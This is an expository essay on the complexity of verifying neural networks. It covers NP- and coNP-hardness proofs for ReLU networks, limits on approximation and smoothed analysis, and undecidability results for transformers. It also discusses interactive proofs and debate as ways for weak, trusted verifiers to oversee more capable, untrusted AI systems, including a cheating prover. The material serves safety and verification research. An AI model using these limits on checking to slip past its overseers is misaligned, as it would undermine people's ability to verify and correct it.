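# Complexity barriers to verifying large neural networks, and what oversight can do instead

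## What is being verified, and the complexity theory it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes the rules that the trained network follows or, if the network is large, can simply read them off the weights. Verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a system behaves as it should, rather than testing it on examples. Complexity theory is the study of how much time and memory problems take to solve, so it bears on the limits of such proofs. It also supplies the ideas behind several proposals for overseeing AI models that are more capable than the people who check them.

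### Three tasks under one name

Network verification means proving that a given network has some property on every input in a stated range. Bollig (2026) gives several examples in *Verification of Neural Networks*. An image classifier is robust if small changes to an image do not change its classification. A network that decides on loans is fair if changing only sensitive features, such as gender, never changes the decision. A small network is equivalent to a large one if both always pick the same class, so the small one can safely replace the large one.

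Answer checking verifies a single output. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives the example of a powerful but untrusted AI system that writes code for difficult programming tasks. A weaker, trusted system has to decide whether a given piece of code meets the requirements of its task. Its verdict doesn't show how the powerful system will behave on the next task.

Computation checking tests whether an untrusted party ran a given procedure as stated. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe the classical form of the problem, in which the checker must take far less time than rerunning the procedure would. Even a bad procedure passes the check if it is run faithfully. If a bank proves that it ran a particular model on a loan application, the applicant learns which model produced the refusal, but not whether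 the refusal was fair.

Much of the disagreement over whether anyone can verify advanced AI comes from mixing these tasks. Checking an answer can be easy even when verifying the network that produced it is hard. For example, anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors, without knowing how the machine that found them works. But a thousand correct answers don't prove anything about the next input. Hammond and Adam-Day write that traditional verification does not scale to the most powerful systems, and they offer a way of checking answers instead, which is more feasible but guarantees less.

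### Networks, specifications and tools

Most of the theory deals with ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each unit outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. One of Bollig's examples has three units and computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). This always equals the larger of x1 and x2, because the last two terms add up to x2 and the first adds x1 − x2 when x1 is larger and 0 otherwise.

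A specification defines which outputs a network may give for which inputs. Here it could require the output to be the maximum of x1 and x2 for all values of both. Bollig compares this network with another of the same shape but with less tidy weights. The second network outputs 3.049 on the input (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so someone who tried those three inputs might think it computes the maximum slightly inaccurately. But on (−5, −5), where the maximum is −5, all three of its units are off and it outputs 0.07. Because tests only sample the inputs, they can miss violations of a specification that covers all of them.

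Many things people want from a network have no specification in this sense. Bollig notes that it is extremely hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need the network. Hammond and Adam-Day assume that their programming tasks, which rest partly on ordinary language and background knowledge, also lack such a specification. In practice, therefore, network verification deals mostly with properties such as robustness, which relate to the task but do not define it.

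A verification tool is software that tries to prove or refute a specification for a given network. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) defines a tool as sound if every proof and counterexample it produces is genuine, and as complete if it produces one or the other for any network in finite time. That time may still be impractically long. An incomplete tool may fail to prove a true specification. According to *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019), such tools handle larger networks and more kinds of unit in exchange, and whatever they prove still holds.

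### A network with two units

The network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) meets its specification if f is at most 1 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 1. We can't test every input because there are infinitely many, but the two units have only four on/off patterns. Once we fix a pattern, f is linear, and its largest value over a region with straight edges is at a corner.

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs with this pattern | f equals | Largest value |
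|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 | 1, at the corner (1, 0) |
| off | on | x2 > x1 | x2 − x1 | 1, at the corner (0, 1) |
| off | off | x1 = x2 | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | none | – | – |

In every case f is at most 1, so the table proves that the specification holds. The same search would disprove the stricter claim that f is at most 0.9 by finding the counterexample (1, 0).

Interval arithmetic is a quicker method that tracks only the range of each quantity. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The second unit's output has the same range, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves that f is at most 2 but not that f is at most 1, because the method discards the fact that the two units are never on together. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. A tool can recover the lost fact by splitting the square into the half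 where x1 is at least x2 and the half where it is not, since one unit is off throughout each half. Branch-and-bound tools repeat such splits.

Each additional unit can double the number of patterns, so N units give up to 2^N. Ten units give up to 1,024 patterns, and three hundred give up to about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some patterns may be impossible, as one of the four was here, but a network can also reach the full number. For example, if a network has N inputs between 0 and 1 and unit i computes ReLU(xi − ½), each unit can be on or off regardless of the others, so all 2^N patterns occur. Yet if the output is just the sum of those units, the network is easy to verify, because one can bound each unit separately. The number of patterns therefore rules out checking them one by one, but not faster methods. Complexity theory provides the terms for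 asking whether such a method always exists.

### Complexity classes and reductions

Complexity theory groups yes-or-no problems by how the work of solving them grows with the length of the input, n. P is the class of problems that some method solves in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat it as the formal counterpart of "efficiently solvable". For example, deciding whether two numbers share a factor greater than 1 is in P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that Euclid's algorithm does this using at most about five times as many divisions as there are digits.

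NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. The standard example, SAT, asks whether some assignment of true or false to each variable in a logical formula makes the formula true. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments, but checking any one of them takes a single pass through the formula. In coNP, every "no" has a short certificate. One coNP problem asks whether a formula is true under every assignment. A single failing assignment proves that the answer is "no", while proving a "yes" seems to require checking all 2^n.

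PSPACE contains the problems a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go, on an n × n board with a limit of n² rounds. The player needs a move that leaves a good answer to every reply, and so on to the end of the game. NEXP is the analogue of NP in which the certificate and the time for checking it may both be exponentially long. Suppose a short program describes a graph with 2^n points by computing, for any two of them, whether a line joins them. Then NEXP contains the problem of deciding whether the points can be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

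An undecidable problem is one that no method solves in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. The classic example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Verifying ReLU networks is at least decidable. Bollig proves this by translating each unit into a statement of the form "either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z", so that the whole question can be expressed in a logic that an algorithm can decide.

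P lies inside both NP and coNP, those two lie inside PSPACE, and PSPACE lies inside NEXP. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than NEXP, but not that it is smaller than NP or even PSPACE, though nearly all of them expect it is. These classes are defined by the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites SAT as a problem whose practical instances are often easy.

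A reduction is an efficient translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer, so a fast method for the second would also give a fast method for the first. The encyclopedia's example starts with a formula made of n clauses, each listing three alternatives, at least one of which must hold. Each clause becomes a triangle with its corners labeled by the alternatives, and a line joins any two corners that contradict each other, such as "p" and "not p". The formula can be satisfied exactly when one can pick n corners with no line between any two of them. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

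*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) poses network verification as a search for an input that meets the input condition but yields an output violating the desired property. Whether such an input exists is an NP question, because a bad input can be confirmed by running the network once. Inputs are real numbers and might need endless digits, but the network's on/off pattern can serve as the certificate instead. Fixing that pattern leaves only linear inequalities, which can be solved in polynomial time. The problem is also NP-complete, as *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) notes. Someone who wants to deploy the network, however, hopes to show that no bad input exists. This is a claim about all inputs, which makes it a coNP question. Most theorists believe that such claims have no short certificates in general, so a proof that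 a network is safe may have to be extremely long.

### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof can convince someone without a written certificate. A powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weak but trusted verifier, who chooses them using coin tosses. Suppose the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that look and feel identical to them. The prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier shows both balls, puts them behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who can see two colours always answers correctly, but if the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A cheating prover therefore survives k rounds with probability 2^−k, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds.

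Two requirements make this a proof system. Completeness means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true claim with high probability. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim, except with small probability. *Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) sets these probabilities at no less than two thirds and no more than one third, and repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict pushes both errors towards zero. Both terms have different meanings for verification tools, where soundness means that the tool never accepts a false claim.

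The game with the balls works only if the verifier flips a coin and hides the result from the prover. Arora and Barak show that without randomness, interaction adds nothing to NP, because the prover could predict every question and the transcript would serve as a written certificate. With randomness, the problems that have interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. Since coNP lies inside PSPACE, a weak verifier can in principle become convinced that a network has no bad input, even if no short written proof exists. However, the general construction may require the prover to run for exponential time.

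### Human judgment as an oracle

All of these results require a mathematically exact claim, which rules out questions such as whether a contract clause means what the client wanted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle such questions with an oracle, a black box that answers each query yes or no in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. They model the instructions an AI system follows as an ordinary computation that consults the oracle whenever a step depends on human judgment. Search results and sensor readings can enter in the same way. Because people are inconsistent, the model also allows an oracle that answers at random, with a fixed probability of "yes" for each query.

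Each query by the prover stands for the model's own prediction of what a person would say, which takes little compute, while each query by the verifier stands for asking an actual person. The number of queries the verifier makes is therefore the amount of human labour that oversight requires, and a useful protocol keeps it small even when the contract has thousands of clauses. Because "correct" can only mean correct according to the oracle, even a perfect protocol will reproduce any blind spot shared by the people behind the oracle.

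Some theorems also stop holding once the oracle is added. A result relativises if it holds whatever oracle is added, and IP = PSPACE does not relativise. Its proof rewrites the individual steps of a computation as algebra, which can't be done for a black box because its steps are hidden. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem is false once computations may consult a black box, so a single prover can no longer convince a weak verifier of everything in PSPACE. Their remedy is to add a second prover who argues against the first, which is the idea behind debate.

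## Why verifying even small networks is computationally hard

Interactive proofs and debate would be unnecessary if someone could prove how a network behaves on every input. There is probably no fast general method for doing this. The main evidence is a reduction that turns any logical formula into a small ReLU network, which has a bad input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verification tool that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve SAT, the problem of deciding whether such an assignment exists, in polynomial time, which nearly all theorists believe is impossible.

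### From a formula to a network

The translation starts from 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which a formula is a list of clauses with three alternatives each, and an assignment has to satisfy every clause. 3-SAT is NP-complete too. A small example is

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z).

Each variable becomes one input of the network, which can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A clause "a or b or c" becomes the score

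1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

If a, b and c are all 0, the unit outputs 1 and the clause scores 0. If exactly one is 1, the unit outputs 0 and the clause scores 1. If two or three are 1, the sum inside the unit is negative, but the ReLU cuts it off at 0, so the clause still scores 1. Without the ReLU, a clause with three true alternatives would score 3 and could make up for clauses that fail.

The inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, and this opens a loophole. If every input is ½, the three alternatives of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause scores 1 whatever the formula says. To close the loophole, the network gets two more units for each variable:

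ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x).

Their sum is the distance of x from ½. For inputs between 0 and 1, this distance is at most ½, and it equals ½ only at 0 and 1.

The network's output is the sum of all clause scores and all these distances. With m clauses and n variables, the output can't exceed m + n/2. It reaches this bound only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause holds, so some input reaches it exactly when the formula is satisfiable. In the example, the second clause's score is 1 − ReLU(x + y − z − 1), and the threshold m + n/2 is 2 + 3/2 = 3.5.

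| x | y | z | First clause | Second clause | Distances from ½ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The first row reaches 3.5, so the formula is satisfiable and the specification "the output is always below 3.5" is false. Apart from a constant, this version of the construction comes from *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022). The network needs 2n + m units in a single hidden layer. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses has about 10^30 assignments, but its network has only 600 units, which is tiny by current standards.

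If the formula is unsatisfiable and the three alternatives in each clause involve different variables, the output stays at least 1 below the threshold. Rounding each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 must leave some clause unsatisfied, with all three of its alternatives rounded to 0. If their values before rounding add up to s, that clause fell at least 1 − s short of its full score, and the inputs' distances from ½ fell at least s short of their maximum total. Together, these shortfalls are at least 1. So the network's output either reaches m + n/2 or never exceeds m + n/2 − 1.

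### Certificates for bad inputs

The reduction makes verification at least as hard as every problem in NP. Searching for a bad input is also no harder than the hardest problems in NP, because the on/off pattern of the units is a short certificate. Given the pattern, we can replace each unit that is on with its weighted sum z, requiring z ≥ 0, and each unit that is off with 0, requiring z ≤ 0. This leaves a linear program, which means maximizing a linear expression under linear inequalities.

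In the example, the certificate might mark the units for x − ½, ½ − y and ½ − z as on and the other five as off. The output is then 2.5 + x − y − z. This pattern requires x ≥ ½, y ≤ ½, z ≤ ½, x + y + z ≥ 1 and x + y − z ≤ 1. The largest output under these constraints is 3.5, at (1, 0, 0), so eight bits are enough to prove that the output can reach the threshold.

Deciding whether some input violates a specification is thus NP-complete, and deciding whether every input meets it is coNP-complete. Bollig proves both statements for a broad family of specifications made of linear inequalities. The reduction also illustrates the asymmetry between the two problems, because proving that the constructed network always stays below m + n/2 amounts to proving that no assignment satisfies the formula. If every safe network had a short proof of safety, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof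 of unsatisfiability.

Verification is hard because each ReLU can be on or off, so each additional one can double the number of combinations to check. Inputs, weights and linear inequalities can all be handled efficiently. Sälzer and Lange conclude that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound. With 20 ReLUs, there are at most 1,048,576 linear programs to solve, however many inputs the network has. More elaborate specifications add little difficulty, because Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) show in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* how to turn any combination of linear inequalities on the inputs and outputs into a question about whether a single output can reach a threshold.

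### Repairs and simpler networks

In an appendix to *Reluplex*, which describes a verification tool of the same name, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated that verification is NP-complete. Their reduction used the same clause scores but a different pair of units, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) with a very small ε, to exclude fractional inputs. They required this sum to lie between 0 and ε, intending to keep x within ε of 0 or 1. But at x = ½ both units are off, so the sum is 0, which is allowed. Sälzer and Lange point out that for any ε up to ½, the requirement allows every x between 0 and 1. This reopens the loophole described above, because with all inputs at ½ the network reaches its target even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

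The 2017 proof that the problem belongs to NP also had a gap. It used the bad input as the certificate, without showing that some bad input can be written with a reasonable number of digits. Using the on/off pattern as the certificate instead fills the gap. It also supplies the missing bound, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of moderate length. Sälzer and Lange first published their repair of both halves of the proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), so the 2017 theorem still holds.

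Later work has mostly looked for restrictions on the network that would make verification easy, but most natural restrictions do not. Sälzer and Lange prove NP-hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks in which each unit takes input from at most two others. They also prove it for networks whose weights and constants are limited to zero, one positive number and one negative number, whatever those two numbers are.

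Restricting the range of inputs does not help either. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is coNP-hard over any input region that contains even a tiny ball. They start from a problem about graphs whose lines carry positive or negative weights: can one split the points into two groups so that the lines running between the groups have a positive total weight? Their network has one input per point. For each line it computes the weight times

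ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi),

which is the weight times the distance between the two inputs, and it adds up the results. If the inputs are 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the output is exactly the total weight between the groups. Take three points A, B and C, with weight 3 on the line AB and −2 on the lines AC and BC. Separating A from the other two gives 3 − 2 = 1, and the network outputs 1 on (1, 0, 0).

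Froese and colleagues show that the network's output is positive for some input exactly when a split with positive weight exists. Halving all the inputs of this network halves its output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin. Adding constants to the units moves the centre of this scaling from the origin to any chosen point. Verifying robustness is therefore no easier in the worst case when the check is limited to a very small neighbourhood of one image.

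### Narrow networks and repeated networks

The networks so far are shallow but wide, with at least one unit for each clause or line. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, October 2026) proved that verification is also NP-complete for deep networks with only four units per layer and a single input between 0 and 1.

With only one input, a single number has to encode the whole assignment. The construction writes this number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and the digit 3 for false. The assignment that makes x true and y and z false becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 31/64. Binary digits would not work, because reading the first one would require the network's output to jump from 0 to 1 as the input passes ½, and the output changes continuously with the input. In the base-4 encoding, the number lies between ¼ and ½ if its first digit is 1 and between ¾ and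 1 if it is 3, so the output can change gradually between ½ and ¾.

For n variables, 2^n numbers in the input interval encode truth assignments, and the rest are meaningless. The hardest part of the proof is constructing a block two units wide that the network applies n times, and whose final output is 0 only very close to a number that encodes an assignment. Further layers read the digits one by one and check the clauses, while one unit per layer carries the error signal forward. Width acts as memory and depth as time, so a few units per layer are enough if there are many layers. With only one unit per layer, the network can compute only monotone functions with few linear pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. The complexity of verification at widths 2 and 3 is an open question.

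*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026), a companion paper, studies the repeated application of the same width-4 block to its own output, as when a neural controller steers a machine step by step. The problem is to decide whether some starting point leads to a forbidden state within T steps. This is NP-complete if the length of the problem grows in proportion to T. If T is written in ordinary digits, a 30-digit T can require 10^29 steps or more, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete. With no limit on the number of steps, it is undecidable, because the repeated block can simulate any computer program and the problem then includes the halting problem.

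Smooth units, such as the sigmoid or the GELU units common in transformers, raise a more basic difficulty. For networks that may combine ReLUs with sigmoid, tanh and logarithmic units, Isac and colleagues prove that an exact verification method exists if and only if some algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether such an algorithm exists, and the question is still open. If a small, fixed error is allowed, however, Bournez and colleagues show that verification is NP-complete at width 6 for all common smooth units.

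### Networks with few inputs

In the 3-SAT construction, the number of inputs grows with the formula. Many practical networks have few inputs, and researchers often assume that even images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than their number of pixels. Having few inputs helps because it limits the on/off patterns that the first hidden layer can produce. Each unit in that layer switches on or off at a boundary, which is a point if the network has one input, a line if it has two and a plane if it has three. A hundred lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions, so in a network with two inputs, at most 5,051 of the 2^100 on/off patterns of a hundred units can occur over a whole region.

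In general, n units and d inputs give on the order of n^d regions, and each further hidden layer can divide every region in the same way. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) describe a brute-force method that lists all of a network's regions and solves linear programs in each. For a network with l − 1 hidden layers of n units each, plus an output layer, this takes about n^((l−1)d) steps, times a polynomial. For n = 100, the first factor grows as follows.

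| Inputs | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 10^12 |
| 5 | 10^10 | 10^30 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 10^60 |

A computer that performs a billion steps per second takes ten seconds to perform 10^10 steps, about a quarter of an hour for 10^12, and about 3,000 years for 10^20.

For some hard problems, a better method can remove d from the exponent of n. One is deciding whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. This problem is coNP-complete, but the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gives a method that takes about (d + 1)^d steps, times a polynomial. For ten inputs (d) and a thousand units (n), (d + 1)^d is about 2.6 × 10^10, whereas n^d is 10^30. Theorists call such problems fixed-parameter tractable, because the number of steps explodes only as d grows, not as the size of the network grows.

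Whether verification is also fixed-parameter tractable was an open question until 2026, when Froese and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, it is not, even with one hidden layer. They reduce from the problem of choosing one point of each colour in a graph with k colours so that a line joins every pair of chosen points. The network has only k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of each input encodes the chosen point of that colour. They number the points so that no two pairs have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies the two points, and a few units can test whether a line joins them. The maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if k such points exist and at least 1 less if they don't.

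The Exponential Time Hypothesis says that 3-SAT takes exponential time. If it holds, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers, and in proportion to the number of layers for any fixed d. Brute force is then close to the best possible general method. Finding a ten-dimensional surface that contains all realistic images would therefore rule out many of the regions, but it would not be enough to make verification easy.

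### Estimates instead of exact answers

An estimate of a network's maximum output, which may be all a deployer needs, is as hard to get as the exact value because of the gap in the 3-SAT construction. The maximum there is either m + n/2 or at most m + n/2 − 1, so any method that estimates it with an error below ½ decides whether the formula is satisfiable. Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 widens the gap to at least 1,000, so no fixed margin of error makes the problem easy. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for the minimum output of networks with a single input and width 4.

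Relative errors are no better. Let F be the output of the 3-SAT network, and pass it through one more unit to get

G = ReLU(F − m − n/2 + 1).

If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum of G is 1, and otherwise G is 0 for every input between 0 and 1. An estimate within a factor of a thousand of the maximum must therefore be at least 0.001 if the formula is satisfiable and exactly 0 if it is not, which is enough to decide satisfiability. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues shows that estimating the maximum within any factor is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, and that having few inputs does not make this problem easy either.

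The same network G shows why Lipschitz constants are hard to estimate. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in the input that caused it. A small constant would certify robustness for all inputs. For example, if the constant is 2, changing the input by 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.02. On inputs between 0 and 1, the constant of G is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and positive otherwise, so an estimate within any factor would also show whether the formula is satisfiable. Froese and colleagues prove that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and that approximating it is NP-hard with two or more. They also find that if the network's weights guarantee that it computes a convex function, one version of the constant, which measures changes by adding up their absolute values, can be computed in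 polynomial time.

Counting bad inputs exactly is harder still. In the two-clause example, six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so six of the eight corner inputs reach the threshold. Counting such inputs means counting satisfying assignments, which is complete for #P, the class of problems of counting certificates rather than deciding whether one exists. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues show that counting bad inputs is #P-complete at width 3 if the input has to be one of the 2^n meaningful numbers. Deciding whether more than half of those numbers are bad is complete for a related class called PP. Whether these two results extend to all inputs between 0 and 1 is open.

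About ten thousand random samples are usually enough to estimate the proportion of bad inputs to within one percentage point, however large the network is. But if only one of 2^100 inputs is bad, sampling will almost certainly miss it, and verification is hard because it must find or rule out such rare cases.

### Random noise in the weights

The weights in these constructions are simple numbers such as 1, −1 and ½, which training would hardly ever produce. If the hardness depended on these exact values, a little random noise in the weights would remove it. Smoothed analysis is the standard way to test this. It lets an adversary pick the worst instance, perturbs that instance slightly at random, and measures a method's average running time over the perturbations. It has explained why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice even though contrived examples make it slow.

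*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding small random noise to a network's parameters does not make exact verification easy. The original weights and constants lie between −1 and 1, and each receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Even with this noise, no sound and complete tool can guarantee polynomial expected time for every starting network, unless randomised methods can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which theorists consider very unlikely.

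The construction described earlier would not be enough to prove this, because its gap stays at 1 as the formula grows, while the combined effect of noise on thousands of weights can grow with the number of clauses. Soltanalian therefore starts from Johan Håstad's stronger theorem that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The network has four units per clause, arranged so that each satisfied clause adds exactly ⅓ to the output and each violated clause adds nothing. Fractional inputs never produce a higher output than rounded ones.

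For a formula with 600 clauses, the maximum output is 200 in the satisfiable case and at most 180 in the other case. A threshold of 190 leaves a margin of 10 on each side. By Soltanalian's bounds, the noise shifts the output by at most about 5.4 on average, even at the input where its effect is greatest. The margin and the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the margin still exceeds the average shift for larger formulas. The probability that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8), where m is the number of clauses. For 600 clauses, this is less than 10^−32.

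Any sufficiently small random disturbance of a hard network will almost certainly leave the answer to the question unchanged, so the hard networks are not isolated points that any disturbance would make easy. But the result only concerns networks near those built from a formula, and Soltanalian says explicitly that it does not show typical trained networks to be hard.

### Worst cases and trained networks

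All of these theorems are about families of networks. They rule out a method that is fast on every member of a family, but they don't establish how long a particular tool will take on a particular network. Sälzer and Lange correctly remark that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions under which they prove hardness, but this only means that those conditions can't guarantee an easy problem. As with SAT, a family that contains some hard cases may still consist mostly of easy ones, though no one has proved that training produces easy networks.

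Verification can take far less work in practice than in the worst case, as the measurements in the *Reluplex* paper show. Katz and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Splitting on every unit would have meant up to 2^300 cases, but the tool could settle many units without trying both states, so it never had to nest its splits anywhere near 300 deep. For one property, it found an input on which a network's output contradicted the lookup table that the network was meant to replace.

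The same experiments show how much difficulty can vary within one network. Katz and colleagues took several inputs and tested whether changing each coordinate by at most δ could change the network's advice. For one input, they proved that it could not for any of the five values of δ they tried.

| δ | Time to prove robustness (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
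| 0.1 | 14,560 |

Making the neighbourhood ten times as wide made the proof take more than 2,000 times as long. For another input to the same network, the proof for δ = 0.1 took only 863 seconds.

This is compatible with the theorem that small neighbourhoods are as hard as large ones. In the network that Froese, Grillo and Skutella built from a graph, the boundaries of all the units pass through the centre of the neighbourhood, so every unit can be on or off however small the neighbourhood is. In a trained network, most boundaries are some distance from a typical input. If the neighbourhood is small enough to avoid all the boundaries, every unit keeps its state and a linear program can settle the question. As the neighbourhood grows, it crosses more boundaries, and more units can be either on or off.

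In practice, the hardest specifications to verify are often those that cover all inputs at once. Katz and colleagues tried to prove that no small change to any input could alter a network's output by much, but succeeded only for small networks. They had to compare two copies of the network, which doubled the number of ReLUs, and had no small neighbourhood of inputs to limit the ReLUs' states.

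## The case that frontier models cannot be certified at all

Despite the theorems about ReLU networks, a tool that needs exponential time in the worst case may still verify a particular network quickly. But several recent papers argue that no tool can certify frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. They draw on results about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, and on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs in general.

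### Transformers and inputs of any length

Unlike a ReLU network, which has a fixed number of inputs, a transformer reads a sequence of symbols that can have any length. At each position in the sequence, a mechanism called attention scores the other positions and uses those scores to decide how much information to draw from each. Deployed models use softmax attention, which draws on all positions but gives more weight to those with higher scores. Theorists often study hard attention instead, which uses only the positions with the highest score.

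*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer encoder, which reads a sequence and returns one number, accepts at least one sequence. If "accept" stands for some forbidden behaviour, the problem is to decide whether any input triggers it. The paper proves that this is undecidable for encoders with hard attention and no limit on input length.

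Their proof uses a puzzle in which a player lays tiles in a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. The rules limit which tiles may lie side by side and which may lie above one another. No algorithm can decide, for every set of tiles and rules, whether some correct triangle begins with one given tile and ends with another. An encoder can check a triangle written out row by row as a sequence. Two layers work out each tile's row and column, and attention then looks up its neighbours. If tiles and rows are numbered from 0, the neighbour in the next row of tile k in row i is tile k + i + 1, so tile 4, in row 2, has to match tile 7. An encoder with four layers can accept exactly the correct triangles, so deciding whether it accepts any input means deciding whether the puzzle has a solution.

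Sälzer and colleagues show that the problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length, which is enough to represent the position numbers. It becomes decidable if every number has a fixed number of bits, as on real hardware. They also prove that if an encoder's position signals repeat after a while and it accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most exponential length, because cutting certain stretches out of a longer sequence leaves the output unchanged. This puts the problem for such encoders in NEXP. With arbitrary position signals, it is NEXP-hard.

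*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives an even harder case at fixed precision. Each position in these transformers attends to exactly one other position, with ties going to the leftmost or rightmost candidate, and attention can be limited to earlier or later positions. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one sequence is EXPSPACE-complete, and so is deciding whether two of them accept the same sequences. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with an exponential amount of memory, and it contains NEXP.

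Verification is hard because even a small transformer can check that its input counts correctly. For example, it can require the input to consist of blocks numbered 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, each with one letter and a separator after the number. To check the numbering, it only has to compare each block with the one before. The shortest acceptable input then has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols, and each further binary digit doubles the number of blocks. If the input must contain many such sequences in a row, the transformer can check every step of a computation that uses exponential memory by comparing each block with the previous block that had the same number. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308.

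| Attention | Input length | Precision | Deciding whether any input is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | unlimited | unlimited, or growing with the logarithm of the length | undecidable |
| Hard | at most n, with n counted in full | any | NP-complete |
| Hard | at most n, with n written in digits | any | NEXP-complete |
| Hard or softmax, repeating position signals | unlimited | fixed | in NEXP |
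| Hard, arbitrary position signals | unlimited | fixed | decidable, NEXP-hard |
| One position at a time, earlier or later ones only | unlimited | fixed | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Softmax, no position signals | unlimited | finite but without a fixed limit | undecidable |

The last row is a 2026 result by Sälzer and co-authors, which Bergsträßer and colleagues report. The NEXP-hard and EXPSPACE-complete cases are worse than the NP-hard case of ReLU networks in that they would not become easy even if P equaled NP, because P is smaller than NEXP.

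### What a context window changes

Deployed language models combine softmax attention and fixed precision with a context window, a maximum length for the input. A bad input that fits in the window can be confirmed by running the model on it. Sälzer and colleagues prove that the bounded problem is in NP for every kind of encoder that runs in polynomial time, provided that the window's full length counts towards the size of the problem. The EXPSPACE result relies on enormous inputs that would not fit in the window, so with a context window the search for bad inputs returns to the same level of difficulty as for ReLU networks.

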